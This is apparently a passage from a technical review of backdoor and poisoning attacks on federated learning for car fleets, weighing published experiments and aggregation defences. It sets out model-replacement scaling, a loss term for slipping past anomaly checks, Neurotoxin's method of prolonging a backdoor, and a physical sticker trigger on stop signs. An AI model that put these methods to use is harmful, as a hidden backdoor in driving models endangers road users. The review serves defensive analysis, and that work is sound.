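Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested untargeted attacks at their lower shares, including new attacks of their own. Their introduction gives these accuracies for plain averaging, with no defence:

| Dataset | Clients (per round) | Rounds | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 (50) | 500 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
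| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 1,000 (25) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 (25) | 500 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That seems too strong for model poisoning, which caused losses of 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase. The paper's FEMNIST figures also conflict, because its results section gives losses of about 2 points from model poisoning and about 5 from data poisoning.

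The model poisoning results depend heavily on how seldom the server selected an attacker. At a share of 0.01%, with 50 clients per round for 500 rounds, FEMNIST training would receive about 2.5 malicious updates in total. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that a single one is enough to ruin a plainly averaged model, and that selecting more clients per round makes this attack stronger. They also note that real systems may select up to 5,000. The same 0.01% gives very different exposure at different round sizes:

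| Cars selected per round | Rounds with an attacker | Malicious updates in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 50 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 250 |

(The percentages are for 100 compromised cars in a million.)

The measure of damage also favours the defender, because it is the drop in the highest accuracy that the model reaches in any round. If an attacker wrecks the model in round 400, its accuracy in round 399 still counts. This is reasonable for an operator who tests every version and keeps the best, but it understates the damage for one who releases the last version. In the smaller datasets, an attacker share of 0.01% is half a client out of 5,000 or a tenth of a client out of 1,000, so those results presumably rest on a simulated chance of selection rather than a fixed group of attackers.

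The evidence that realistic shares of compromised clients do little harm is much stronger when the server has some defence. With any of three robust aggregation rules, the simplest of which caps the size of each update, the attacks lowered accuracy by at most 1 point at those shares. Even with 1% of clients compromised, the loss stayed below 1 point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. Accuracy was unaffected under two of the rules and fell by less than 5 points under the size cap.

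Data poisoning was weaker still, because it needed implausible amounts of data to do much harm to a model built by plain averaging. For the figures in the first table, each attacker trained on 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest client had roughly 20 to 50. Limiting how many examples one client may use largely removed the effect. In a car, though, the training program itself has to enforce the limit.

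Shejwalkar and colleagues found that when the clients are organizations, data poisoning by a small share of the organizations' users had no effect, even on plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning in this setting, arguing that contracts and professionally maintained software make it unlikely. Their data poisoning result depends on many honest organizations diluting a bad one, so it may not apply to NVIDIA's driving federation, which had only two clients.

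### Why the conclusion doesn't settle the question for backdoors

All of these experiments concern untargeted attacks, which try to make a model worse on ordinary images. Such an attack has to overcome the updates from honest cars, which all push the model towards getting those images right. Honest cars seldom or never record a backdoor's trigger, so their updates do not directly oppose the backdoor.

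Shejwalkar and colleagues make much the same distinction in their appendix. Simple label flipping had no effect as an untargeted attack, even on an undefended system, but they cite earlier work in which it inserted a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. They also cite an experiment in which a single attacker made a model aggregated by plain averaging misclassify one chosen example every time.

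Their measure, overall accuracy, would not reveal a backdoor, so choosing the version with the highest accuracy gives no protection against one. The sampling arithmetic and the estimates of what it costs to compromise many devices apply to backdoors, but the finding that small shares of compromised devices are harmless does not.

### Whether more attackers make a backdoor stronger

In *SoK*, a review with experiments, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested how the number of attackers affects a backdoor. They started from the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020. In DBA, several clients each train on one piece of a trigger, such as one of four small bars, and the attacker later shows the model all the pieces together. Xie and colleagues reported that this attack was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than having one client train on the whole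 trigger.

That comparison changed two things at once, because it split the trigger and also used four attackers instead of one. Lian and colleagues found no study among the 19 they reviewed that compared a split trigger with a whole one while keeping the same attackers. They therefore ran the missing comparison. Their simulations had 100 clients, with 10 selected at random per round. The attackers were active for 200 rounds, and 100 rounds of purely honest training followed. Each comparison used the same data and the same sequence of selected clients. These are the attack success rates for one image network on CIFAR10, averaged over five repetitions:

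| | End of the attack | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, whole trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four attackers, whole trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four attackers, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |

Adding attackers raised the attack's success rate in every configuration across 875 runs, 20 of which did not finish. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, with the largest gain coming from comparing 14 attackers with one. With four attackers, the largest average gain was 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and unsplit versions had the same chance to tune their training.

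The number of malicious updates seems to matter more than the number of machines that send them. In one test, the attackers scaled up their updates to give them more influence. After 100 further honest rounds, a single client that had done this four times came within 6.1 points of four clients that had each done it once. A fleet owner who counts only compromised cars would rate the single client as a quarter of the threat posed by the four.

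Results on the German traffic-sign benchmark show the same order of importance but smaller effects. Going from one attacker to four added about 8 points at the end of the attack and 12.5 points after the honest rounds. Splitting the trigger into bars placed close together lost about 1 point. Moving the bars to the four corners of the image turned that loss into a gain of 1.5 points at the end of the attack and 2.6 points after the honest rounds.

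Splitting the trigger changed what the model learned. In models trained on separate pieces, the most effective single piece had a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. Tests for a split backdoor should therefore include the individual pieces as well as the whole trigger.

### Attackers who always get selected

Random selection can give an attacker far fewer places per round than a published experiment does. According to Lian and colleagues, the original DBA image experiments had 100 clients, 10 places per round and 4 attackers. In the repeated version of the attack, all four attackers took part in every attack round, so the attacker had 4% of the clients but 40% of the places in those rounds. Under random selection, about 35% of rounds would include at least one of the four, and all four would be selected together about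 once in 19,000 rounds.

Lian and colleagues say that most later work samples clients at random, but of the 15 papers they checked that use DBA as a benchmark, 8 do not state how attackers enter a round. In 5, attackers are guaranteed places or every client takes part, and only 2 sample clients. To apply a success rate to a fleet, a reader needs to know how many malicious updates the server received.

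### Applying the results to a large fleet

Each of Lian and colleagues' 100 clients would contribute an average of 20 updates over 200 rounds, each with a tenth of the round's weight, for a total of two rounds' worth. The 100 compromised cars in the million-car fleet together contribute 0.05 of a round's worth over 500 rounds, one-fortieth as much. An attacker would need about 4,000 cars to match the single simulated attacker over those 500 rounds.

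The estimate is crude because a backdoor fades between malicious updates, and the same total weight may have less effect when split into tiny portions. It also applies only if the server limits the size of an update. In the test with scaled-up updates, even a single update raised the attack success rate to at least 90% before the backdoor faded. An attacker could therefore need anywhere from one vehicle, if an undefended server selects it at the right time, to several thousand.

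Lian and colleagues tested small digital patches on image classifiers, with either 4 or 14 attackers among 100 clients, and did not test triggers that occur naturally in a scene. Each configuration had only five repetitions. They added the traffic-sign and 14-attacker runs after seeing the main results and label those runs exploratory. Having more attackers almost certainly helps the attack, but the size of the gain in a real fleet is unknown.

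### How one attacker can become many clients

An owner who alters one car controls one client. In the million-car fleet, that car has about a 39% chance of taking part at least once in 500 rounds. Altering more cars one at a time is slow and expensive, so the low ceilings that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose seem reasonable for this kind of attacker.

Arguments that an attacker could compromise only a few cars are less convincing when a whole model line shares a flaw. Cars of the same model often run the same software on the same hardware, and if an attacker can exploit a flaw remotely, compromising another car may take almost no extra effort. The number of compromised cars could then jump directly from a handful to a large part of the fleet.

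A third possibility is a Sybil attack, in which one computer pretends to be many clients, none of which needs to be a real car. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system already blocks this, so their ceilings do not apply to a server that accepts anyone who connects.

For a fleet of 1,000,000 with 1,000 selected per round, the differences are large:

| Attacker | Clients controlled | Malicious updates per round | In 500 rounds |
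|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of one altered car | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Group with 100 altered cars | 100 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Someone exploiting a flaw in 5% of the fleet | 50,000 | 50 | 25,000 |
| Someone adding 10,000 false identities | 10,000 | 9.9 | 4,950 |

An attacker could also reach many clients by tampering with the road instead of the cars. If someone put stickers on a sign at a busy junction, every passing car would record it, though only mislabelled recordings would do harm.

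### What certificates and attestation prevent

A per-vehicle certificate is a digital credential that an authority issues to one car so that the car can prove its identity to the server. If the authority checks that each car exists, certificates stop one computer from posing as 10,000 cars. They also let the server trace an update to a particular car, limit how often that car takes part and exclude it later.

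A valid vehicle certificate does not show that an update is honest. Liu and Papadimitratos build their system on these certificates but still assume that some malicious clients hold valid credentials, either because an attacker registered them properly or because malware later infected an honest car. A flaw shared across a vehicle model line would give the attacker thousands of genuine certificates.

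A permanent certificate would let the server track a car, so to protect privacy, the system that Liu and Papadimitratos describe uses pseudonyms that last from minutes to hours. The server can link a client's updates within a training job, which it needs to build a record of bad behaviour, but not across jobs. A car excluded from one job could therefore return in the next unless the authority traces and revokes its pseudonyms, which the design allows. The authority also has to prevent a car from using several valid pseudonyms at once, or one car could pose as several.

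Hardware attestation checks a client's software rather than its identity. A protected chip in the device measures the running program and signs the result, and the server refuses clients that aren't running the approved program. Done well, this blocks simulated cars and cars whose owners have replaced the training program, which makes model poisoning much harder.

Attestation does not verify that the approved program is training on truthful data, so an attacker can pass the check and still poison the data by feeding the program mislabelled images. The signed measurement also describes the software at only one moment, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the approved program later may go unnoticed. If the flaw is in the attestation system itself, every car with that flaw can attest to software it isn't running.

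## How a few vehicles put a backdoor into the shared model

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must get the compromised car to produce a model that contains the backdoor but otherwise works normally. The backdoor must also persist after the car's update is averaged with updates from honest cars. Even then, later rounds of honest training tend to gradually remove it.

### Training one model for two tasks

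The attacker wants the model to give correct answers on clean images and the attacker's chosen answer on triggered ones. These goals seldom conflict in a large network, because its millions of parameters give it ample capacity to learn an exception to its normal behaviour. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put ten backdoors into a word-prediction network at once. Each worked at least 90% of the time immediately afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than 1%. Small networks may have less spare capacity. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Hammer and Anvil* that one of their attacks did worse on a small digit-recognition network. They suspect the network's size was the reason, although the task was also simpler.

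The goals conflict when the training examples don't teach the network to limit the backdoor to inputs with the trigger. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a pixel pattern as the trigger and "bird" as the target label, the attacker needed 20,000 clean images. With too few clean images, the network classified most images as birds, which any accuracy test would catch.

### Replacing the shared model in one round

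A car that trains on a mix of clean and triggered images normally has little effect on the shared model, because averaging dilutes its update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame this with model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges the update to cancel the dilution.

Suppose ten cars take part with equal weights. If $w_t$ is the current model and $u_k$ is the update from car $k$, the server computes

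$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} u_k$$

Let car 10 be the compromised one, and let $X$ be the backdoored model that the attacker wants every car to receive. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for $u_{10}$ gives

$$u_{10} = 10\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{9} u_k$$

The attacker can't see the other nine updates. If they roughly cancel one another, their sum is close to zero and

$$u_{10} \approx 10\,(X - w_t)$$

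The attacker multiplies the desired change by ten because the server will divide it by ten. For example, if a parameter is 2.00 and the attacker wants 2.03, car 10 sends +0.30. The new value is 2.03 if the other nine updates sum to zero. If the other nine cars each send −0.02, their sum is −0.18 and the new value is only 2.012.

The cancellation doesn't have to be exact. Putting the enlarged update back into the server's formula gives

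$$w_{t+1} = X + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{9} u_k$$

After model replacement, the shared model is the backdoored model plus one step of honest training, so the attack works if that step is too small to undo the backdoor. Early in training, the step may be large because the model is still learning patterns that all the cars' data share, and the honest updates are similar. Near convergence, the updates mostly reflect differences between the cars' data and largely cancel out, so model replacement works best when the model is almost finished.

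A compromised car with a share $p$ of the total weight multiplies its change by 1/$p$. The factor is 1,000 in an equally weighted round of 1,000 cars, and it grows if the server applies only part of the average. Two compromised cars in the same round can share the scaling, so in an equally weighted round of ten, each would need a factor of only five. Hiding the exact factor from clients gives little protection, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues got high attack success rates with factors well below the one that fully replaces the model.

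### What the 2018 experiments found

Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran their main image experiment on CIFAR10 with 100 simulated clients and selected 10 at random each round. The server used plain averaging and didn't limit the size of updates. It applied only a tenth of the average to the shared model, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars as birds if they had green paint, a racing stripe or a vertically striped wall behind them. Only the attacker had training images with these features.

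One enlarged malicious update in a single round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% and left accuracy on clean inputs unchanged. A single update that was not enlarged failed to insert the backdoor at all. When attackers took part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%.

However, the test for each trigger used only three held-out images, rotated and cropped to make 1,000 versions. The backdoor clearly survived changes of position, but three images are weak evidence that it works on green cars in general.

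The experiment showed that under plain averaging, one client can replace the shared model in a single round. A server that limits the size of each update removes most of that ability, so the result doesn't predict how well the attack would work against a fleet with this defense.

### Making the update look normal

The same paper offers a variant for servers that look for unusual updates. The attacker adds a penalty to the training loss:

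$$L_{\text{model}} = \alpha\, L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{ano}}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ covers both the clean and the triggered images. $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the model would be by the server's check, for example by its distance from the current shared model. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two, with lower values giving more weight to hiding. The method assumes that the attacker knows which check the server runs, which is a sensible assumption for a defender.

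If the server checks only the length of each update, a lone attacker can train normally and then enlarge the update up to the permitted length. For example, if the limit is 15 and the unscaled update has length 3, the attacker can multiply it by 5. This moves the shared model halfway to the backdoored one in a round of ten cars, but only 0.5% of the way in a round of 1,000.

Differences between honest cars make hiding easier, because a server that rejects everything unusual would also lose what a car learned in snow.

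### One large update or many small ones

The alternative to a single large update is to send modest ones over many rounds. The two methods leave different evidence.

An enlarged update stands out in the round when it arrives. In the ten-car example, it is ten times as large as the change the attacker wants, and near convergence it would probably be much larger than the honest updates. A server that can read individual updates can reject or shrink it. With secure aggregation, the server can read only their sum, so an unusually large sum might show that something went wrong without identifying the car.

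In a gradual attack, each malicious update can be as small as an honest one, but the updates push the model in a similar direction round after round. To detect this, the server has to recognize each car and keep a history of its updates. It could do this in a trial with 40 cars. In a fleet of a million with 1,000 selected per round, a given car takes part about once in 1,000 rounds, so the server collects almost no history for it. The server would have to look for similarities between the updates of different cars instead.

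*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) regards model replacement as less realistic than gradual poisoning because it assumes a more powerful attacker. It also says that a client attacking alone has to use more poisoned data, which makes detection easier, and that its backdoor may fade between rounds. That judgement suits a small federation where the same clients keep returning. But an attacker with one car in a national fleet may never be selected for a second round, which leaves only model replacement through one large update or data poisoning with a negligible effect.

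The attacker also can't choose when the server selects the car, so they can't count on attacking when the model is near convergence. But if a company keeps training a finished model on new data, the model stays near convergence and every round is a good time to attack.

### Why honest training erodes a backdoor

Normal training on uncompromised cars can remove the backdoor as a side effect. Each car changes parameters to improve the model on its own images, and some of those parameters also carry the backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a backdoor that depends on one parameter. If training on ordinary driving images also changes that parameter, any later round may undo the attackers' change.

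As a rough model, suppose each honest round has a 5% chance of erasing the backdoor. The chance that the backdoor survives falls below half after 14 rounds. If the chance of erasure is 1% per round, this takes 69 rounds. A real backdoor usually fades gradually instead of vanishing in one round, but the example shows why small differences in how much honest cars disturb it greatly affect how long it lasts.

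Several results from Bagdasaryan and colleagues fit this account. Backdoors inserted early in training disappeared quickly, while those inserted near convergence tended to last. The striped-wall trigger worked better than the green cars, perhaps because green cars resemble cars that honest clients train on. Even a fairly weak backdoor in the word-prediction network worked for more than 20 rounds. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, made up 94% of that network's parameters. A client changes only the embeddings of words in its own text, so honest training hardly disturbs a rare trigger phrase. Image networks use most of their parameters on every picture, so a backdoor in a car's camera network may not last as long.

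The success rate of the image backdoors dropped after the attack round, then rose again without any further malicious update. According to the paper, the attacker had trained in small steps and reached a backdoored model close to the shared one but surrounded by models without the backdoor. Honest updates first moved the shared model away from that point, and later training often moved it into another region where the backdoor worked. A tester who sees a low success rate in one round therefore can't conclude that the backdoor is gone.

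The backdoor also stops fading when training stops. If the company releases the model as it stands ten rounds after the attack, whatever remains of the backdoor stays in that version for as long as cars use it.

### Slowing the erosion

Zhang and colleagues' attack, Neurotoxin, puts the backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change. It relies on a small fraction of the parameters accounting for most of the size of an honest update. The attacker uses the previous round's combined change to predict which parameters honest clients will change most next. The malicious client then trains the backdoor as before, but without changing those parameters.

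The attack worked best when the attacker avoided only the few per cent of parameters that honest clients use most. With one set of trigger phrases, the backdoor lasted 187 rounds when the attacker avoided 3% of the parameters, 22 rounds at 15%, and 1 round at 35%. These heavily used parameters are also useful for learning the backdoor, so an attacker who avoids too many of them can't implant it properly.

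Zhang and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves during which the attack success rate stays above 50%. In all their tests the server limited the size of updates, and the attacker controlled one client in each attack round. They measured these lifespans:

| Task | Attack rounds | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, 10 clients per round | 40 | 11 | 67 |
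| Next word, 10 clients per round | 80 | 44 | 197 |
| Next word, 100 clients per round, different trigger | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 250 | 116 | 279 or 405 |
| CIFAR100 photographs | 200 | 943 | 1,723 |

(The paper gives both figures for Neurotoxin on CIFAR10.)

In the table's photograph tests, the attacker uses targeted label flipping, relabeling ordinary images of one class as another without adding a trigger. Updates from honest clients that hold images of that class directly counteract the attack. CIFAR100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR10, so each client has fewer images of the affected class, which probably explains why the backdoor lasts longer. A backdoor for inputs that honest clients never encounter could last even longer. In two other tests with unusual images, the effect faded too slowly to measure.

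However, Neurotoxin gave no significant improvement on GPT-2, a larger language model with about 120 million parameters, because an ordinary backdoor was already easy to insert and slow to fade. If the same is true of large driving networks, an attacker may not need a special method to make a backdoor last.

Gaps between malicious updates shorten the backdoor's lifespan. When the attacker took part in every other round instead of every round, its lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 11 for the ordinary attack and from 70 to 51 for Neurotoxin. In the large fleet with 100 compromised cars, the average gap is about ten rounds, so these tests probably overstate how well a backdoor would build up there.

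When the server added a little random noise to every parameter, the ordinary attack's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13 and Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 41. Noise disturbs rarely used parameters as much as frequently used ones, which removes part of Neurotoxin's advantage.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how sharply the attacker's loss curves around the backdoored model. If λ is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, moving the parameters a distance ε in that direction raises the loss by roughly ½λε². On CIFAR10, λ was about 899 for the ordinary attack and 210 for Neurotoxin. Moving them 0.05 would therefore raise the attacker's loss by about 1.12 for the ordinary attack and 0.26 for Neurotoxin. These figures agree with the measured lifespans but don't prove that lower curvature made Neurotoxin's backdoor last longer.

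Later attacks have adopted the idea. The attack in *Beyond Corner Patches* estimates which parameters matter most for clean images and changes those less. Its attackers stay active until training ends, so the results don't show how long the backdoor would last without them.

A defender can compare these lifespans with the release schedule. If a fleet ran one round a night, a backdoor that lasted 279 rounds would be in every version released over about nine months.

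### From corner patches to features of the scene

A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene itself, such as the striped wall, rather than a patch of altered pixels. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used semantic triggers in 2018, but according to *Beyond Corner Patches*, most later evaluations used artificial patches, often in a corner of the image.

The attacker can choose a trigger that already occurs on roads, such as a particular car colour, or an object that someone has to place there. A common feature would activate the backdoor in many places without further action, but it would also appear in honest cars' recordings with correct labels, and training on those would erode the backdoor. A placed object is rarer, so the backdoor should last longer. It also lets the attacker decide where the backdoor takes effect, but someone has to go to the sign to put the object there.

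*Beyond Corner Patches* uses the German traffic-sign benchmark to test a placed object as the trigger, a small blue cap just above a stop sign. Eight clients, two of them malicious, hold 500 images each and all take part in every round. For each malicious client, the attacker uses an image-editing model to add the cap to 100 stop signs and relabels them as another sign that governs priority. The client also keeps the unedited originals, so it has matched pairs of images that differ only in the cap.

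The malicious clients train with the loss

$$L_{\text{mal}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{sep}} L_{\text{sep}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}} L_{\text{reg}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual two-part backdoor loss. $L_{\text{sep}}$ compares the network's internal representations of the two images in a pair, just before the final classification, and adds a penalty if they are too similar. This teaches the network to respond to the cap and ignore the rest of the picture. $L_{\text{reg}}$ is the average squared distance between the client's parameters and the shared model's, which keeps the update close to normal. The two λ values set how much each term counts.

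The paper calls the attack SABLE and compares it with a simpler one that uses the same cap but lacks the two extra terms. Neither enlarges its update. The comparison covers FedAvg and four rules meant to resist malicious updates:

| Rule | How it treats updates | Success, simple attack | Success, SABLE | Clean accuracy, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Averages them all | 96.6% | 100% | 97.4% |
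| Trimmed Mean | Drops extreme values of each parameter | 97.8% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| MultiKrum | Keeps those closest to the others | 63.4% | 98.4% | 92.5% |
| FLAME | Filters by clustering, then limits the rest | 98.8% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| FilterFL | Tries to filter out backdoor components | 89.8% | 90.0% | 72.9% |

The extra terms made a large difference only under MultiKrum. The simple attack worked elsewhere, which isn't surprising when a quarter of the clients are malicious and take part in every round. FilterFL also reduced clean accuracy to 78.9% with no attacker present. The attack was less successful in a second task, where sunglasses made the model predict black hair. FLAME limited SABLE's success rate to 59.8% with one of the two networks tested.

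Both attacks use the cap, so the experiment measures the benefit of the extra loss terms, not of a natural trigger over a patch. The paper concludes that tests with corner patches underestimate the threat. This is plausible, but showing it would require a comparison with a patch attack trained under the same conditions.

Someone could put such a cap on a road sign without access to the camera feed, and a passer-by might take it for a prank.

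The study does not show that this would work. Its caps are digital edits, and the editing team discarded the unconvincing ones by hand. Real cameras capture signs from changing distances and angles, in rain and at night. The benchmark's images are also already cropped around a sign, whereas a car has to find the sign first, and a system that crops tightly around the plate might cut out the cap. The paper leaves tests with physical objects to future work.

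### When a backdoor survives

A backdoor that changes the model a lot is easy to notice, and one that changes it only slightly may be easy to remove. Fenaux and colleagues turn this trade-off into a theory. They describe an attack by its deviation δ, the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

$$\delta = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\bar{u}_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar{u}_{\text{malicious}}] \,\big\rVert$$

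They divide defences into two types. Filters and robust aggregation rules stop attacks whose deviation is above some threshold δ₁. Removal methods, such as further training of the combined model on a small clean dataset, erase backdoors whose deviation is below another threshold δ₂. With both in place, a backdoor can survive only if

$$\delta_2 < \delta < \delta_1$$

Suppose the filter catches every deviation δ above 4 and the clean training erases every one below 3. An attacker who knows both thresholds can aim for 3.5. If the clean training could erase everything up to 5 without ruining the model, no deviation would survive both defenses. The penalty for looking unusual lowers δ to get the backdoor past the filter, but the theory shows that this also makes the backdoor easier to remove.

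Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap completely, and they tested this on CIFAR10 with 20 clients. Their attacker knows the server's rule and sees every honest update before sending its own, which is more than a real attacker could expect to know. Against seven existing or single-type defences, it needed between one and four malicious clients to succeed. The researchers then combined clean training with each of six filters and aggregation rules. Three combinations held even with eight malicious clients, and they also held on unevenly distributed data and on handwritten digits. The other three failed against two or four malicious clients, so having one defence of each type is not always enough.

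The conjecture remains unproven, and the argument for the two thresholds is informal. The single distance δ also leaves out much about an update, including which parameters it changes. Neurotoxin shows that the choice of parameters affects how long a backdoor lasts, although the three successful combinations held Neurotoxin's success rate to about 4% or less. Clean training on the server can take larger steps than ordinary rounds do, so it may remove a backdoor that outlasts training by honest clients.

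Saying a defence "held" is also generous for a safety-critical model, because Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as unbroken while the attack success rate stays below 50%. On CIFAR10, the three successful combinations left attack success rates of 14%, 27% and 36%. Their clean accuracy was 75% to 80%, compared with about 85% for an undefended model under the same number of attackers. At a 36% attack success rate, a sign recognizer would misread more than one in three stop signs that carried the trigger.

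## Choosing a rule for combining the vehicles' updates

Under plain averaging, an attacker who controls a single car can move the shared model any distance by sending a large enough update. Robust aggregation rules prevent this by ignoring extreme updates, limiting the size of each update or checking updates against trusted data. No rule tested so far reliably keeps out every backdoor, and some make the model noticeably less accurate even when nobody attacks.

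An example shows how the rules differ. Five cars each return a change to the same parameter. The four honest cars send 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.2, which average 1.0625. The attacker sends 10, which raises the plain average to 2.85, more than twice the largest honest value. Below, *n* is the number of updates in a round, *f* the number of malicious ones and *d* the number of parameters.

### Median, trimmed mean and geometric median

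The coordinate-wise median sorts the cars' values for each parameter and takes the middle one. In this example, the median is 1.15, and it would still be 1.15 if the attacker sent 10,000. The trimmed mean drops the *k* largest and *k* smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With *k* = 1, the server averages 1.0, 1.15 and 1.2 and gets about 1.12. Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018).

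The operator has to choose *k*, and *KeTS* (2025) points out that it must be at least the number of attackers. If the car that sent 1.2 were replaced by a second attacker sending 10, trimming one value from each end would leave 1.0, 1.15 and 10. The result would rise to 4.05, while the median would stay at 1.15.

Both rules work best when honest cars send similar values. Suppose three honest cars each raise a different parameter by 1 and leave the other two unchanged. Each parameter then receives updates of 1, 0 and 0, so the median update is 0 and the model learns nothing.

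The geometric median avoids this by treating each update as a single point instead of splitting it into parameters. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\arg\min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - u_i \rVert$$

With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, 1.15. For the three cars that change different parameters, it gives each parameter one third, the same as the plain average. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui proposed the rule for federated learning in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019), and comparisons often list it as RFA. The geometric median has no simple formula, so the server approximates it by averaging repeatedly, each time giving less weight to the updates furthest from the previous result.

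The trimmed mean suits an operator who can reliably estimate the maximum number of attackers in a round. The median doesn't require this estimate, but it can reduce accuracy far more. The geometric median is the more natural choice when honest cars learn different things.

### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Krum selects the one update that has the closest neighbours and discards the rest. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced it in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, call it the first rule with a proof of resistance to Byzantine clients in distributed training. Each update gets the score

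$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to $u_i$. With five updates and one attacker, that means two neighbours. The nearest neighbours of 1.15 are 1.2 and 1.0, so its score is 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.025. The scores of the other honest updates are 0.0725 for 0.9, 0.0325 for 1.0 and 0.0425 for 1.2. The attacker's score is about 156. Krum therefore selects 1.15.

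In a round of 1,000 cars, Krum would use one car's update and discard the other 999. Multi-Krum instead averages the *m* updates with the lowest scores. If the server keeps four of the five updates, it gets 1.0625, which equals the average of the honest updates.

In a network with millions of parameters, an update can differ greatly from the others in a few parameters and still be close to them overall, so a rule that uses distance alone can miss it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault designed Bulyan for this problem in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). The server first uses Krum's scores to choose a set of updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages only the values nearest the set's median.

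Bulyan needs at least 4*f* + 3 updates, or seven for one attacker, so the five-car example is too small. If two more honest cars send 1.05 and 1.1, the server can keep the five updates with the lowest scores. These updates range from 1.0 to 1.2, and the server averages the three nearest their median to get 1.10.

All three rules require the operator to guess *f*, which has to cover the round with the most attackers, not the average round. In the earlier 40-car trial, Bulyan could tolerate one attacker per round, and about a quarter of rounds would have more. Krum could tolerate three, and only about 0.2% of rounds would have four.

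Multi-Krum makes sense for a small trial like that one, where the server often receives updates from most cars and can use a cautious *f*. It is harder to justify in the million-car fleet, where most rounds contain no attacker and each discarded update probably came from an honest car.

### Clipping, and how much it slows an attacker

Norm clipping limits the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. An update longer than the limit *M* keeps its direction but shrinks to length *M*:

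$$\text{clip}(u) = u \times \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{M}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

With a limit of 1.5, the attacker's 10 becomes 1.5, the honest updates stay the same, and the average of the five updates is 1.15. With a limit of 1.0, the server would also shrink two of the honest updates, and the average would be 0.98. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested this defence against backdoors in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019).

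Clipping also puts a ceiling on what an attacker can achieve over many rounds. If the attacker sends *K* malicious updates in equally weighted rounds of *n* cars, they can move the model by at most

$$\frac{K \times M}{n}$$

Suppose a backdoor requires a total shift of 2 and the limit on each update is 1.5. One attacker in a round of ten moves the model by at most 0.15, so it must take part at least 14 times. In rounds of 1,000, one update moves the model by at most 0.0015, so the 50 malicious updates expected in the million-car fleet move it by at most 0.075 in total, under 4% of the required shift. The attacker would need at least 1,334 malicious updates, which would take about 2,700 compromised cars if the server selects cars at random.

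These numbers assume a required shift of 2, which an operator can't measure without knowing the trigger. Some backdoors may need much less. The calculation also leaves out updates from honest cars, which may erode the backdoor between attacks or happen to push the model in the attacker's direction. Honest cars that record a tampered scene and give it the wrong label would add to the shift. Finally, the calculation assumes equal weights. If the server weights clipped updates by their reported image counts, a car that exaggerates its count can exceed the ceiling.

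Clipping takes little computation and doesn't require an estimate of *f*, so it is a sensible minimum defense for any large fleet. It is much weaker in a small trial where the same attackers keep returning.

Some systems also add random noise to the combined model, a method called weak differential privacy (Weak-DP) in comparisons of defenses. The noise is meant to disrupt the small, precise changes that carry a backdoor. It also disrupts what the model learned from honest vehicles, so the operator has to find a noise level that weakens the backdoor more than it reduces accuracy on ordinary driving images.

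### Centred clipping with momentum

An attacker can stay within a length limit and still push in the wrong direction. In the example, an attacker who sends −1.5 passes the limit of 1.5 unchanged and drags the average down to 0.55. Centred clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi's *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), instead limits how far an update may lie from the previous round's result, *v*:

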